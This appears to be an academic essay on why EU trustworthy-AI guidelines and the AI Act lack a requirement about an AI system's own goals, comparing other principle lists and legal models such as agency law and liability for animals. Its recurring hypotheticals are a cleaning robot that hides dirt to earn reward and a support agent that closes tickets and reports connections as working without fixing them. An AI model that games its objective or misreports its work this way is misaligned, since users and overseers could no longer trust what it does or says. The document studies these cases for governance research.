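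Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that a legal system's past affects which concepts it uses and whether it deals with a problem at all. An approach is hard to change if many other parts of the law depend on it. By this measure, the idea that only people and organisations have purposes is very hard to change, because the GDPR's rules on controllers and the product rules on intended purpose both depend on it. But a goal requirement could leave that idea untouched, because the duty would fall on the developer.

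### What happens to a rule when it moves

Path dependence concerns why people keep a legal category, while the debate over legal transplants concerns what happens when they use it elsewhere. In 1974 the Scottish legal historian Alan Watson argued that law grows mainly by borrowing. For instance, lawyers in societies very different from Rome had adopted Roman rules. If Watson was right, we can learn little from a borrowed rule about what the borrowing society needs, because lawyers copy what they know and respect.

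In the same year, Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer at Oxford, compared some borrowed rules to a carburettor, which a mechanic can move from one car to another, and others to a transplanted kidney, which the recipient's body may reject. He thought rejection was most likely when a rule was closely tied to a country's distribution of power.

Pierre Legrand went further in 1997 and called legal transplants impossible. In his view, a rule consists of its words and the meaning a particular culture gives them, and another country can borrow only the words. Gunther Teubner argued a year later that a borrowed rule acts as an irritant and sets off unplanned changes in the receiving system. His example was the duty of good faith, which British law had to absorb because of an EU directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts.

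These writers mostly had borrowing between countries in mind. So does Almada (2025), who asks in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* whether the Act will spread. He describes a legal transplant as a non-EU country adopting provisions that follow the Act's approach. The AI lists mainly involve borrowing within one legal system, from data protection, non-discrimination and product law to AI.

A rule that moves between countries usually governs much the same thing as before, such as a sale or a lease, but under different courts and a different legal culture. Moving a rule between fields changes what it governs while many of the lawyers and institutions stay the same, so a mismatch may be harder to notice. A British lawyer who meets good faith in a European directive knows that the concept is foreign, but a European lawyer who meets "accuracy" in an AI law may assume it has the same meaning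 as in the GDPR.

Lawyers do not all share one culture either. According to an essay on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the AI Act's duty to reduce risks until the remainder is acceptable is "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Safety engineers have long worked with the idea of acceptable risk, which anti-discrimination lawyers may find alien. Teubner's theory would predict such friction, as well as unplanned changes in product law as it absorbs AI.

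A rule moved to another field can also lose an unstated assumption that made it work. Product law can focus on the maker's intended purpose because a lift cannot pursue a different one. An AI system may do so, and then the same wording no longer covers everything that can go wrong.

### What holds the EU to its course

Lasmar Almada and Petit use institutional path dependence as one of three themes in their analysis of the AI Act. In the 2023 version, the other two are the pacing problem (technology changes faster than law) and "a mismatch between means and ends". They examine the Act and how well it will work, so their argument does not automatically apply to the 2019 list.

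Almada's own chapter describes the inherited constraints on EU lawmaking. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and many of its powers concern the single market. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws so that this market works, and Article 16 lets it protect personal data. The legislators based the AI Act on both, using Article 16 for certain rules on biometric systems. Article 19 lets the EU act against discrimination, but only if all the governments in the Council agree.

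These powers left the Commission several options. Almada points out that the EU modelled the Digital Services Act on consumer protection and the Digital Markets Act on competition policy. He also notes that the HLEG had recommended an approach to AI based on principles and adapted to each sector. Almada may overstate the contrast with the AI Act, because the experts also wanted the EU to consider compulsory duties for some systems. But the Commission had other models and could have chosen one of them instead of product safety.

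Treaty powers are also a poor example of self-reinforcement. Article 114 does not grow stronger each time the EU uses it, and it was as hard to amend in 2008 as in 2021. It limits legislators much as a budget does. The organisations that grew up around product law and data protection law are better candidates.

The network of existing authorities is one source of path dependence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the authorities that supervise AI systems have the powers that a 2019 regulation gives to market surveillance authorities for other products. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which already checked how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, also supervises their AI systems. Almada notes that the product safety approach let the EU draw on institutions with decades of experience. Each new law of this type adds to that experience, which is a reason to choose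 the same institutions again.

Standards bodies work in a similar way. Almada expects companies to find the technical standards practically unavoidable because the Act's requirements are so abstract. Companies that have learned to work with such standards have an interest in getting more of them, and a committee that has written a dozen already has the staff and procedures to write another. The EU's product rules have also influenced manufacturers abroad. Expertise may play a comparable role in "GDPR mimesis", since people who know the GDPR can quickly learn a law that resembles it.

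Trained staff are the closest equivalent to the typists. According to Silicon Continent's *The Strange Kafka World of the EU*, the authorities that apply the AI Act must employ people who understand AI, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and existing standards. Officials already report trouble filling these posts. All of these specialisms except AI are well established. An authority that wanted to examine a system's own goals would need people with a rarer skill, and it would have to justify hiring them even though no specific duty requires that work.

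Nobody has measured how much harder these organisations made it to take a different approach, so the last condition for path dependence is the least certain. Almada also describes other causes. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an automated system led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of people, made AI a prominent political issue. France and Germany almost caused the negotiations over general-purpose models to fail because they wanted to protect their start-ups. Public anger and national interests therefore mattered even where the mechanisms of path dependence were strongest.

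These mechanisms were weaker for the 2019 guidelines. Treaty powers bind the EU's legislators, but the HLEG wrote non-binding advice. It needed neither Article 114 nor a supervisory authority, and no treaty prevented it from adding a requirement on goals. If path dependence affected its list, it did so through the members' training, the documents they read, and their wish to write something companies and officials would recognise, and those influences are harder to document than the effect of a treaty article.

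### Four predictions and their rivals

The prediction about legal ancestors is the easiest to confirm but the least useful for telling the theories apart, because old laws and new lists may address the same harms for the same good reasons. Stronger evidence would be an inherited feature that no longer fits, like a keyboard arranged to prevent jams on a machine that cannot jam. The AI Act's first draft may be an example. Almada notes that it was based on the assumption that each system has a narrow set of tasks, which suits lifts but not general-purpose AI.

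Comparing lists is a better test if their authors worked independently, since lists copied from one another are not separate evidence. If engineers or officials outside the reach of these laws also left out goals, European law cannot be the whole explanation. If they included goals, the law becomes a more plausible cause, although their different interests and expectations about AI might explain the difference just as well.

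The prediction about the drafters has two versions, which require different evidence. If the drafters overlooked goals, the subject should be absent from their drafts, consultations and meetings. If they had no category for goals, the subject should appear there but end up under another heading, such as robustness. It would count against the theory if the drafters had discussed a separate requirement and rejected it for reasons unrelated to existing law.

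The last prediction is layering, in which lawmakers add new rules on top of old ones that stay in place. A concern about goals should then enter the law as one more risk to assess or one more entry in a technical file. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) similarly describes the Act as an extension of existing product safety mechanisms to fundamental rights. Lawmakers may also reuse a procedure because it works, so layering is evidence of path dependence only if the old form distorts the new concern.

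The requirement may be missing for four other reasons. The drafters may have responded to the harms visible at the time, or bargained until only acceptable entries remained. They may have thought systems with troublesome goals were a long way off, or preferred measurable properties.

| Explanation | Legal ancestors | Lists written without these legal models | The drafters and goals | Later additions |
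|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependence | Many, including features that fit badly | Different, and more likely to cover goals | They overlooked the subject or had no heading for it | Old forms with new contents |
| Harms of the time | Some, because old laws addressed the same harms | Similar, if the drafters saw the same harms | They knew of the problem but had seen little damage from it | New rules soon after new kinds of harm |
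| Bargaining | Many, since companies already had to accept those duties | Different, depending on who took part | Somebody proposed a requirement and others weakened or blocked it | New rules when the balance of power changes |
| Disbelief in advanced AI | No particular number | More likely to cover goals if the authors expect advanced AI | They considered the subject premature | New rules once more capable systems appear |
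| Ease of measurement | Some, where law already supplied a test | Similar, since testing is no easier elsewhere | They saw the problem but knew no test for it | New rules once researchers develop tests |

The column on the drafters separates the explanations best, because the evidence differs depending on whether somebody blocked a proposal or nobody made one. Timing also helps. If rules about goals followed publicised accidents or better testing methods, that would favour the explanations based on harms or measurement. If lawmakers did nothing for years after those accidents and methods appeared, that would support path dependence.

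Disbelief in advanced AI does not fully explain why the list leaves out wrong goals, because even a cleaning robot can acquire one. The explanation works only if the drafters associated the whole subject with much more powerful machines. Ease of measurement does not fully explain the list either, because it includes societal well-being, which hardly anyone knows how to measure for a single system.

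The explanations can also be connected. Researchers have many ways to measure unequal selection rates partly because discrimination law gave employers a reason to calculate them. If no law ever gave companies a reason to test for a system's own goals, fewer people would have developed such tests, and drafters could truthfully have said that none were ready. The lack of tests would then be the immediate reason for the omission, and path dependence would be one cause of that lack.

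## Did lists drawn up outside European law include a category for goals?

One prominent list, the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers agreed on in California in 2017, includes a principle about the goals of AI systems. The best-known lists by engineers, Chinese institutions, the OECD and the US standards agency NIST have no separate goal requirement, although some touch on the subject. If European law alone had kept goals off the European list, we would expect most lists written elsewhere to include them.

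### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organised a conference at Asilomar in January 2017 for people from universities and companies. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reports that all three of the centre's co-founders gave talks or appeared on panels, and that sister institutes from Cambridge and Oxford took part. Many participants therefore already worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

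According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the conference organisers collected opinions from existing reports, looked for overlaps and condensed them into a set of principles, which they revised after surveying the attendees. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles and added new ones, sometimes producing several versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version. The final list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants.

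The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include a requirement for goals. Under the tenth principle, "Value Alignment", developers should design highly autonomous systems so that "their goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they operate.

The principle is vague about how developers could provide such assurance, and it probably doesn't apply to a cleaning robot, because it covers only "highly autonomous" systems. The participants also didn't define human values. Their second principle lists which values AI should be aligned with as one of the subjects that need research funding.

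The Future of Life Institute credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with helping to pioneer the idea of value alignment. He often explains it with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Anca Dragan, who researches robots at Berkeley, told the Institute that robots will optimise whatever people tell them to rather than revolt. The principle's wording covers both the robot that hides dirt and the one that learned to follow walls, but Dragan's remark fits only the first, because the second robot's training objective was not the problem.

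The participants put value alignment under "Ethics and Values", next to safety and privacy, and used a separate heading, "Longer-term Issues", for subjects such as superintelligence. They therefore did not treat goals as a problem only for the distant future, and people who cared more about present harms could still sign. Some signatories had doubts about the longer-term principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought that the principle on future capabilities seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI and distracted from problems such as job losses.

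This list also includes a requirement about goals, alongside an entry that closely resembles data protection law. That entry, the twelfth principle, is two places away from the goal requirement and gives people the right to "access, manage and control the data they generate".

A 2023 California resolution, available on LegiScan, recites the Asilomar principles, including value alignment. Reciting them imposes no duty on developers.

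### Engineers, Chinese institutions, the OECD and NIST

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, published *Ethically Aligned Design* in successive versions between 2016 and 2019. The second version had 250 contributors, according to *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). The general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design* concern human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and the misuse of technology, but not goals. The document covers goals in separate chapters on embedding values in autonomous systems and on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

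Two Chinese lists appeared in 2019. In May, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles together with universities, research institutes and an industry alliance. The principles call for AI research to conform to human values and encourage research into the risks of superintelligence. In June, an expert committee advising the Chinese government published eight governance principles, among them fairness, respect for privacy, and systems that are secure and controllable. Neither list obliges a developer to find out what goals a system pursues. The Beijing AI Principles omit this duty even though they address superintelligence, so disbelief in very advanced AI cannot explain every omission.

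The OECD's five AI principles set no standard for a system's objectives, although the OECD definition of AI mentions them. The principles came from an expert group with members from governments, companies, trade unions and campaigning organisations, and the member states' governments endorsed them in May 2019. When the governments revised the text in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that shows undesired behaviour, which helps once somebody has noticed the behaviour.

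NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress had asked for a voluntary framework. The framework takes several definitions from international standards. For instance, it defines validation as evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, and this definition comes from ISO 9000, the general standard on quality management. American officials thus arrived at much the same category as European product law, intended use, through an engineering standard.

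| List | Who drafted it | What the drafters drew on | Goal requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Conference participants from universities, companies and research institutes | Existing reports on AI and surveys of participants | Yes, for highly autonomous systems |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016 to 2019) | Volunteers, 250 of them for the second version | Human rights, ethics and engineering practice | Not among the general principles, but a chapter covers embedding values |
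| Beijing AI Principles (2019) | A research academy with universities, institutes and companies | Ethical principles already in circulation | No, but they encourage research on superintelligence |
| Chinese governance principles (2019) | An expert committee advising the government | National AI policy | No, but systems should be controllable |
| OECD principles (2019) | An expert group, then the member governments | Human rights and earlier OECD standards, including those on privacy | No |
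| NIST framework (2023) | A federal agency, after public consultation | International standards and the OECD's definition of AI | No, but systems should be valid for their intended use |

### How value alignment disappeared in a merger

The High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted principles that the AI4People researchers had merged from six lists. It named those lists in note 6 of its December 2018 draft, with Asilomar first. The Asilomar principle on value alignment was therefore only two documents away from the European guidelines.

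Floridi and colleagues counted 47 principles in the six lists. They left out Asilomar's five principles on research issues but kept the rest, including value alignment. They took only the general principles from the IEEE document, so the comparison excluded its chapter on embedding values. They concluded that their five principles, the four from medical ethics plus explicability, "capture the meaning" of all 47.

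The paper shows where many of the Asilomar principles went.

| Asilomar principle | Where AI4People discusses it |
|---|---|
| Common good | Beneficence |
| Arms race, recursive self-improvement, capability caution | Non-maleficence |
| Human control | Autonomy |
| Shared benefit, shared prosperity | Justice |
| Transparency | Explicability |
| Value alignment | Not mentioned |

Value alignment might fit under non-maleficence, and AI4People came very close to the question of goals when it discussed that principle. It found it unclear whether the lists were meant to restrain the people who develop AI or the technology itself, and compared the two to Frankenstein and his monster. It concluded that there was no need to choose, because the aim was to prevent harm, whether from human intentions or from "the unpredicted behaviour of machines". If only harm matters, a principle about goals adds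 nothing to a principle about results. But the robot that pushes dirt under a cabinet has a wrong goal long before the dirt makes anyone ill.

AI4People treated the principle of human control in a similar way. Under the Asilomar principles, humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI systems "to accomplish human-chosen objectives". AI4People turned this into a principle that people must be able to decide what to delegate and to take decisions back. It left out the separate question of whether the machine pursues the objective that people chose.

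The word "alignment" did remain, but with a different meaning. In one of their 20 recommendations, the researchers wanted the public to help assess which tasks should never be delegated to AI, "to ensure alignment with societal values". Here, the word applies to people's decisions about delegation.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the loss. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist and one of the paper's 13 authors, had told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that value alignment was the Asilomar principle "closest to my heart". She wanted to extend it to systems that only assist people who make the final decision.

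The way the lists were merged explains the loss better. The AI4People researchers looked mainly for what the lists had in common. They added explicability to the four medical principles because all six lists called in some form for understanding AI decisions and holding someone to account for them. Only one list had a separate entry for value alignment. This also helps explain why the Europeans went beyond existing law for explicability and not for goals, since merging lists tends to keep only the new ideas that many of them share.

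The High-Level Expert Group on AI welcomed this kind of convergence because it covered "most of the principles" and made clear what they all aimed at. That was a more cautious claim than AI4People's, and the experts counted 45 principles where AI4People had counted 47. They seem to have relied on the merged result without rechecking each entry.

The phrase "value alignment" later returned to policy documents. The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) described how to embed values in AI systems throughout their life. Virginia Dignum, another of the AI4People authors, was among those who introduced it. Its examples of human values are justice, privacy and agency, which the European list already covered. A developer could embed all three and still not know whether the finished system was pursuing some other goal.

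### What the large comparisons found

Three studies compared dozens of lists. The most thorough is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They collected 84 documents, the last of them from April 2019. They found 27 through web pages that collect links to AI guidelines, 28 by searching Google for phrases such as "AI principles", 17 through references in the documents, and 12 while analysing the rest.

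Two researchers then labelled each relevant passage in the texts and grouped the labels. Of 3,457 labels, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, which fell into 11 groups. Transparency appeared in the most documents, 73. None of the 11 groups is about a system's own goals.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jobin and colleagues drew their groups from the existing literature on ethics. The groups include beneficence and non-maleficence, as in medical ethics, and Effy Vayena, one of the paper's three co-authors, had also worked on AI4People. The Asilomar list is among the 84 documents, but its principle on goals has no visible effect on the results. The researchers mention aligning AI with human values only as one strategy for doing good, and for it they cite the IEEE's document and one from Smart Dubai, a government office in the United Arab Emirates.

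An appendix lists a theme called "Goals/Purposes/Intentions", so the subject did come up in the documents. The theme appears under impact assessment, separate from the ethical principles, and its label does not distinguish a system's goals from the intentions of the people who run it.

In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 documents, including both Chinese lists, and found eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in nearly all, and the promotion of human values in about two thirds. This last theme comes closest to a goal requirement, but it covers the purposes people use AI for and the means they use. A hospital that bought its cleaning robot to prevent infections would satisfy it.

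In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff examined 22 guidelines. He considered documents up to five years old, chose those that covered the field broadly, and left out most company policies. His sample includes the European guidelines and two versions of the IEEE's, so it overlaps with the other two samples.

### Did the drafters list what they could measure?

Hagendorff noticed that the most frequent entries, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, are those that have technical solutions or could have them. A company can remove names from its data or calculate selection rates, but fixing the way AI changes people's relationships at work is much harder. If drafters preferred properties that engineers can measure, a goal requirement had little chance in 2019, regardless of the law.

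The counts by Jobin and colleagues allow a rough test of this idea. The last column of the table is an informal judgement of what developers could measure at the time.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Could developers measure it in 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Hardly, since a good explanation depends on the listener |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Partly, with several conflicting formulas |
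| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | Partly, for example through accident rates |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Hardly |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Partly, for example with differential privacy |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | Hardly |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Hardly |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | Partly, through surveys |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | Largely, since electricity use is easy to record |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | No |
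| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | No |

On this evidence, ease of measurement is a poor explanation for how often a property is listed. Transparency and responsibility are both hard to measure but more common than privacy, so drafters plainly did not require a metric before listing a property. Sustainability, which includes the energy that AI consumes, is one of the easiest to measure and one of the rarest. Dignity and solidarity do fit the explanation, since they are rare and nobody can measure them.

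The Asilomar list is another counterexample, because it covered the goals of highly autonomous systems in 2017, when nobody had a reliable test for them. Its safety principle deals with a similar difficulty by stating that systems should be safe "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The European experts could have qualified a goal requirement in the same way, since their list was voluntary and nobody could be fined for failing an uncertain test.

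Measurability probably matters more once a list is in use than during drafting, because a company that has to report progress under seven headings will do the most work on the ones it can measure. It may also have mattered more to some drafters than to others. NIST is a measurement agency, and measuring risks is one of the four functions in its framework, so a property without a test would have fit poorly in its list. The lack of a test is unlikely to have decided what the European group of 2019 left out, since its list included societal well-being.

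### Six lists are fewer than six pieces of evidence

The lists were not written independently. Nine of the 84 documents in the sample by Jobin and colleagues are related: the six lists that AI4People merged, the AI4People paper, the European guidelines that used it, and a later edition of the IEEE document. An idea that passed through all nine is counted nine times.

Borrowing was partly deliberate. Floridi conceded in 2019 that the guidelines were "not very original or innovative", but thought originality would have been a little worrying after half a century of discussion. By his count there were already more than 70 sets of principles, and he observed that organisations felt pressure to publish their own for fear of being left behind. That pressure gave them a reason to start from existing headings.

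NIST wrote its framework in a country without a GDPR or a general law on AI, but produced a similar list with no requirement on goals. The Chinese committee's eight principles follow much the same pattern. European statutes were therefore not necessary for a list to leave out goals.

A broader version of the legal explanation is still possible, because American drafters also had familiar categories from their country's older laws on personal records, discrimination and product safety, and the OECD had its privacy guidelines. Testing whether such categories keep goals off a list would require lists by people who had never worked with those categories, and there are probably none.

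The Asilomar list supports the prediction that lists written without the same legal models are more likely to cover goals. But its drafters also differed from the European experts in that they included many specialists in the risks of advanced AI, needed no government approval, and had room for 23 entries. Any of these differences could explain why its tenth principle covers goals.

The AI4People merger is better evidence, because its sources included a goal requirement and its final list did not. The early choice of a few shared headings made it harder for an unusual idea to survive, roughly as a theory of path dependence would predict. But those headings came from medical ethics. This is the only case where the loss can be traced from document to document, and the people sorting the ethical principles were philosophers and scientists whom no statute required to leave goals out.

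## Did the law have other models that deal with an agent's own goals?

The law did have other models. In cases about brokers who put their own interests first, dogs that bit and defendants who claimed they meant no harm, courts have long considered what the person or animal was trying to do or inclined to do. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might be treated as legal persons, but by the end of 2019 two expert groups had advised against it. Their published reasons mostly concern who should pay for damage, with little on whether a developer should have to find out what goals a robot pursues.

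### Brokers, employees, dogs and defendants

*Agency law* governs people who act for others, such as brokers and estate agents. An agent owes the client a duty of loyalty, so a court examines whose interests the agent served. An estate agent who takes a secret commission from the buyer must usually hand it over, even if the seller got a fair price. The result of a similar test for AI would depend on whose interests a system serves when its own reward and its user's interests diverge. The broadband provider's support agent, which closes tickets without repairing the connection, would fail it even in a month when nobody complained.

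*Employer's liability* makes a company pay for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work. In English and American law, the company may escape liability if the employee was pursuing his own aims. In 2020, for example, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. Under an AI version of this rule, a court would examine whether a harmful act served the assigned task or some other aim. But copying the rule exactly would be a mistake, because the company using an AI system would then escape liability in just those cases where the system had the wrong goal.

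Liability for animals is the closest legal model for a requirement about an AI system's goals. Under the traditional common law rule, the keeper of a dog is liable without fault if he knew that it had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. A court looks at the dog's past behavior and what the keeper knew about it, and doesn't have to determine what goes on in the dog's mind. If a similar rule applied to AI, a court would examine whether the developer knew of a harmful tendency from tests or earlier incidents.

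*Criminal intent* separates people who act to bring about a result from those who only foresee it or carelessly risk it. Judges and juries infer the difference from conduct, such as what the defendant did when the first attempt failed. An AI version would examine which result the system adjusts its behaviour to reach. In 2018 Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a similar formal definition. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would have had no reason to prefer the action had that result been certain anyway. The robot would have no reason to push dirt under the cabinet if the camera picture were certain to look clean, so by this definition it intended a clean picture.

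Three of these four models normally apply only after harm, whereas a list of requirements has to guide developers before release. But some laws also require tests of disposition in advance. The German state of Hesse requires owners of certain dog breeds to obtain a permit, and one condition is that the dog passes a temperament test, in which an examiner exposes it to strangers, noise and other dogs to see how it reacts. Testing a cleaning robot in rooms unlike the ones where it learned would follow the same logic.

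### The Parliament's electronic persons

The idea of a new legal status for robots came from the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, starting with Delvaux's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). The full Parliament adopted a resolution on 16 February 2017, but it could only ask for a law, because the Commission decides whether to propose one. The Commission could refuse but had to give its reasons, as EUbusiness explained.

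The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) observed that robots which learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions" had become more and more similar to agents. It argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can count as a simple tool in the hands of its maker, owner or user. It also raised the question of whether robots fit any existing legal category or need one of their own.

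Members of the European Parliament then asked the Commission to study six options for compensating victims, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund. The last and best-known option was to create a specific legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated robots would be "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Members insisted that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

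Electronic personality would not have worked as a model for judging a robot's own goals. If the hospital's cleaning robot were an electronic person and knocked over a patient, a court would have to establish the injury, its cause and how much money the robot's fund contained, but not whether the robot was trying to clean the floor or to make the picture look clean. Members had started from the observation that robots behave like agents, but they had also decided "to start with civil liability issues", so they focused on who would pay for the harm.

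One passage came closer to addressing what a robot learns. Members thought a trainer's responsibility should grow with the length of the training, and they distinguished between skills a robot gets from training and skills it learns by itself. This line is hard to draw for the robot that hides dirt, because an engineer wrote the rule about points and the robot discovered by itself that hiding dirt earns them.

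The resolution also contained much of what later appeared on the trustworthy AI lists. Members wanted ethical guidance based on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, the four principles from medicine, a year before AI4People proposed them. They mentioned privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and human control, and wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records the logic behind their decisions. A draft code for engineers, annexed to the resolution, defined beneficence as the principle that robots "should act in the best interests of humans". This is close to a duty of loyalty, although the code applied to engineers, not robots, and included no method for checking whether a robot met it.

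### The open letter

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter to the Commission opposing electronic personality. According to Gizmodo, 156 experts from 14 countries had signed it when newspapers reported it in April. By 8 June it had 257 signatories. Euronews (2018) quoted their view that the new status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

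The signatories argued on technical grounds that Parliament had overestimated robots. Parliament had assumed that nobody could prove who was liable for damage caused by self-learning machines, and the signatories thought this assumption was based more on science fiction and sensational press announcements than on actual robots.

The legal argument, which UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces in full, considered three models. Giving a robot the status of a human being would give it human rights, such as dignity or a right to be paid, which would conflict with the rights of people. Company status would require human beings to represent and direct the robot, and in the signatories' view a robot has none. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, would be very complicated and would still need a human trustee.

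MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reports a further worry, that manufacturers would escape responsibility. This is the most persuasive objection, since a company could sell a robot with a small fund and leave victims to share the money in it.

The human rights argument is weaker. James Hughes, a sociologist interviewed by Gizmodo, called it circular. Legislators can also grant a legal status without the rights of human beings, as they do for companies. The robot ethicist Kate Darling, who had not signed the letter, also opposed electronic personality. She noted that a cat makes autonomous decisions too, yet nobody holds it legally responsible. Her comparison is a good reason not to make robots legal persons, but the law on animals also allows courts to consider an animal's tendencies when they decide whether its keeper must pay.

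Members had defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control. In RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), an academic who signed after a seminar at Utrecht University asked how anyone would know that a computer is "taking decisions", since one could say the same of even the Game of Life, a simulation that follows a few simple rules. The post also reports doubts about whether the EU had the power to create a new civil law status for robots.

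The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, about two weeks after the press reports. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, found it remarkable that the Commission's announcement did not mention electronic personhood. So by the time the High-Level Expert Group on AI first met that June, the best-known proposal for treating robots as agents had already become an embarrassment.

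The High-Level Expert Group on AI published *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after its ethics guidelines. According to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, the group urged policymakers not to establish legal personality for AI systems or robots.

### What the liability experts rejected and what they kept

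The Commission had appointed a separate Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies to study who should pay for harm these technologies cause. The group's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes.

These experts made a more careful argument than the open letter. They accepted that a legal person need not have human rights, and that in theory its status could consist only of duties. But a duty to pay compensation is useless unless the debtor has money. If a self-driving car were liable for its own accidents, somebody would have to pay its insurance premiums or give it assets. If the money fell short, legal personality would cap compensation, and victims would sue whoever profited from the car. If there was enough money, victims would get what existing law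 could already give them, and personality would change nothing. Harm from even fully autonomous machines can generally be traced to risks that existing people or companies are responsible for. Where it cannot, the experts preferred new duties for those people or companies.

The experts kept the comparison with human helpers. If a hospital would have to pay for a surgeon's mistake, it should also have to pay for a surgical robot's, even if it chose and maintained the robot with all due care and nobody could have foreseen the fault. The experts called this *functional equivalence*. They recommended it to national legislators and judges as much as to the EU, because member states have very different rules on employers' liability. German employers can defend themselves by showing that they chose and supervised the employee carefully. In Austria, a person who knowingly uses a dangerous helper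 is liable for the harm that helper causes, much like the keeper of a dangerous dog.

Many countries make an employer liable only if the employee did something wrong, so the experts had to decide what counts as misconduct by a machine. This difficulty with the comparison matters for a goal requirement. They discussed it "in some depth" without reaching a final conclusion, but they preferred to compare the machine with a human being and, once machines cause less harm than people, with other machines on the market. A surgical robot that makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would has clearly misbehaved. This test is based on the outcome, so a robot that made long cuts because it was trying to finish quickly would be treated the same as one with a faulty sensor.

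Their proposal on strict liability also did not depend on the machine's tendencies. The experts wanted operators to pay regardless of fault for machines that can typically cause significant harm in places where others are at risk, and they named delivery and cleaning robots as candidates. The robot's weight and speed were chiefly what mattered. Their advice on evidence came closest to the rule on dogs. If a technology is known to have potentially harmful features, a court might take that into account when deciding how much a victim has to prove.

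The EU has taken up little of this. In October 2020 the Parliament itself dropped the idea of electronic personality. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. An *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) from civil society organisations criticised that decision. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, but it concerns defects in products.

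### The current debate about AI intentions

Since AI agents became widely available, legal scholars have returned to these models, mostly without electronic personality.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions. Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew, so a company could benefit by replacing an employee with a program that has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin would close this loophole with objective standards. A court could compare the program's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, or presume that the program intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. If the support agent told a customer that her connection works without checking it, the company could be held responsible because a careful employee would have checked first.

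The main advantage of this approach is that courts need not decide whether a program has a mind. But an objective standard applies to conduct, so it would not distinguish between two robots that do equally well in every test but have different goals. A developer who did not look for such differences might still be careless, but only if reasonable care already required it.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* draws on agency law and the economics of delegation. Anyone who hires a human agent faces three problems: the agent knows more than they do, has discretion, and may be disloyal. AI agents raise the same problems, and the support agent is an example of all three. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work. Commissions and the threat of dismissal influence people who want money and a career, and it is difficult to monitor software that acts very fast and for reasons nobody can read.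 So agency law describes the problems well but is less help in solving them.

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter went further in *Law-Following AI* (2025), proposing that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. A corrupt official today needs subordinates, some of whom will refuse to commit crimes for him, but an obedient AI agent would remove that safeguard. They suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. A requirement to follow the law would cover what a system is disposed to do, including when nobody is watching, so it comes close to a requirement about the system's goals. It would still leave out wrong goals that are legal, such as getting dirt out of sight by pushing it under a cabinet.

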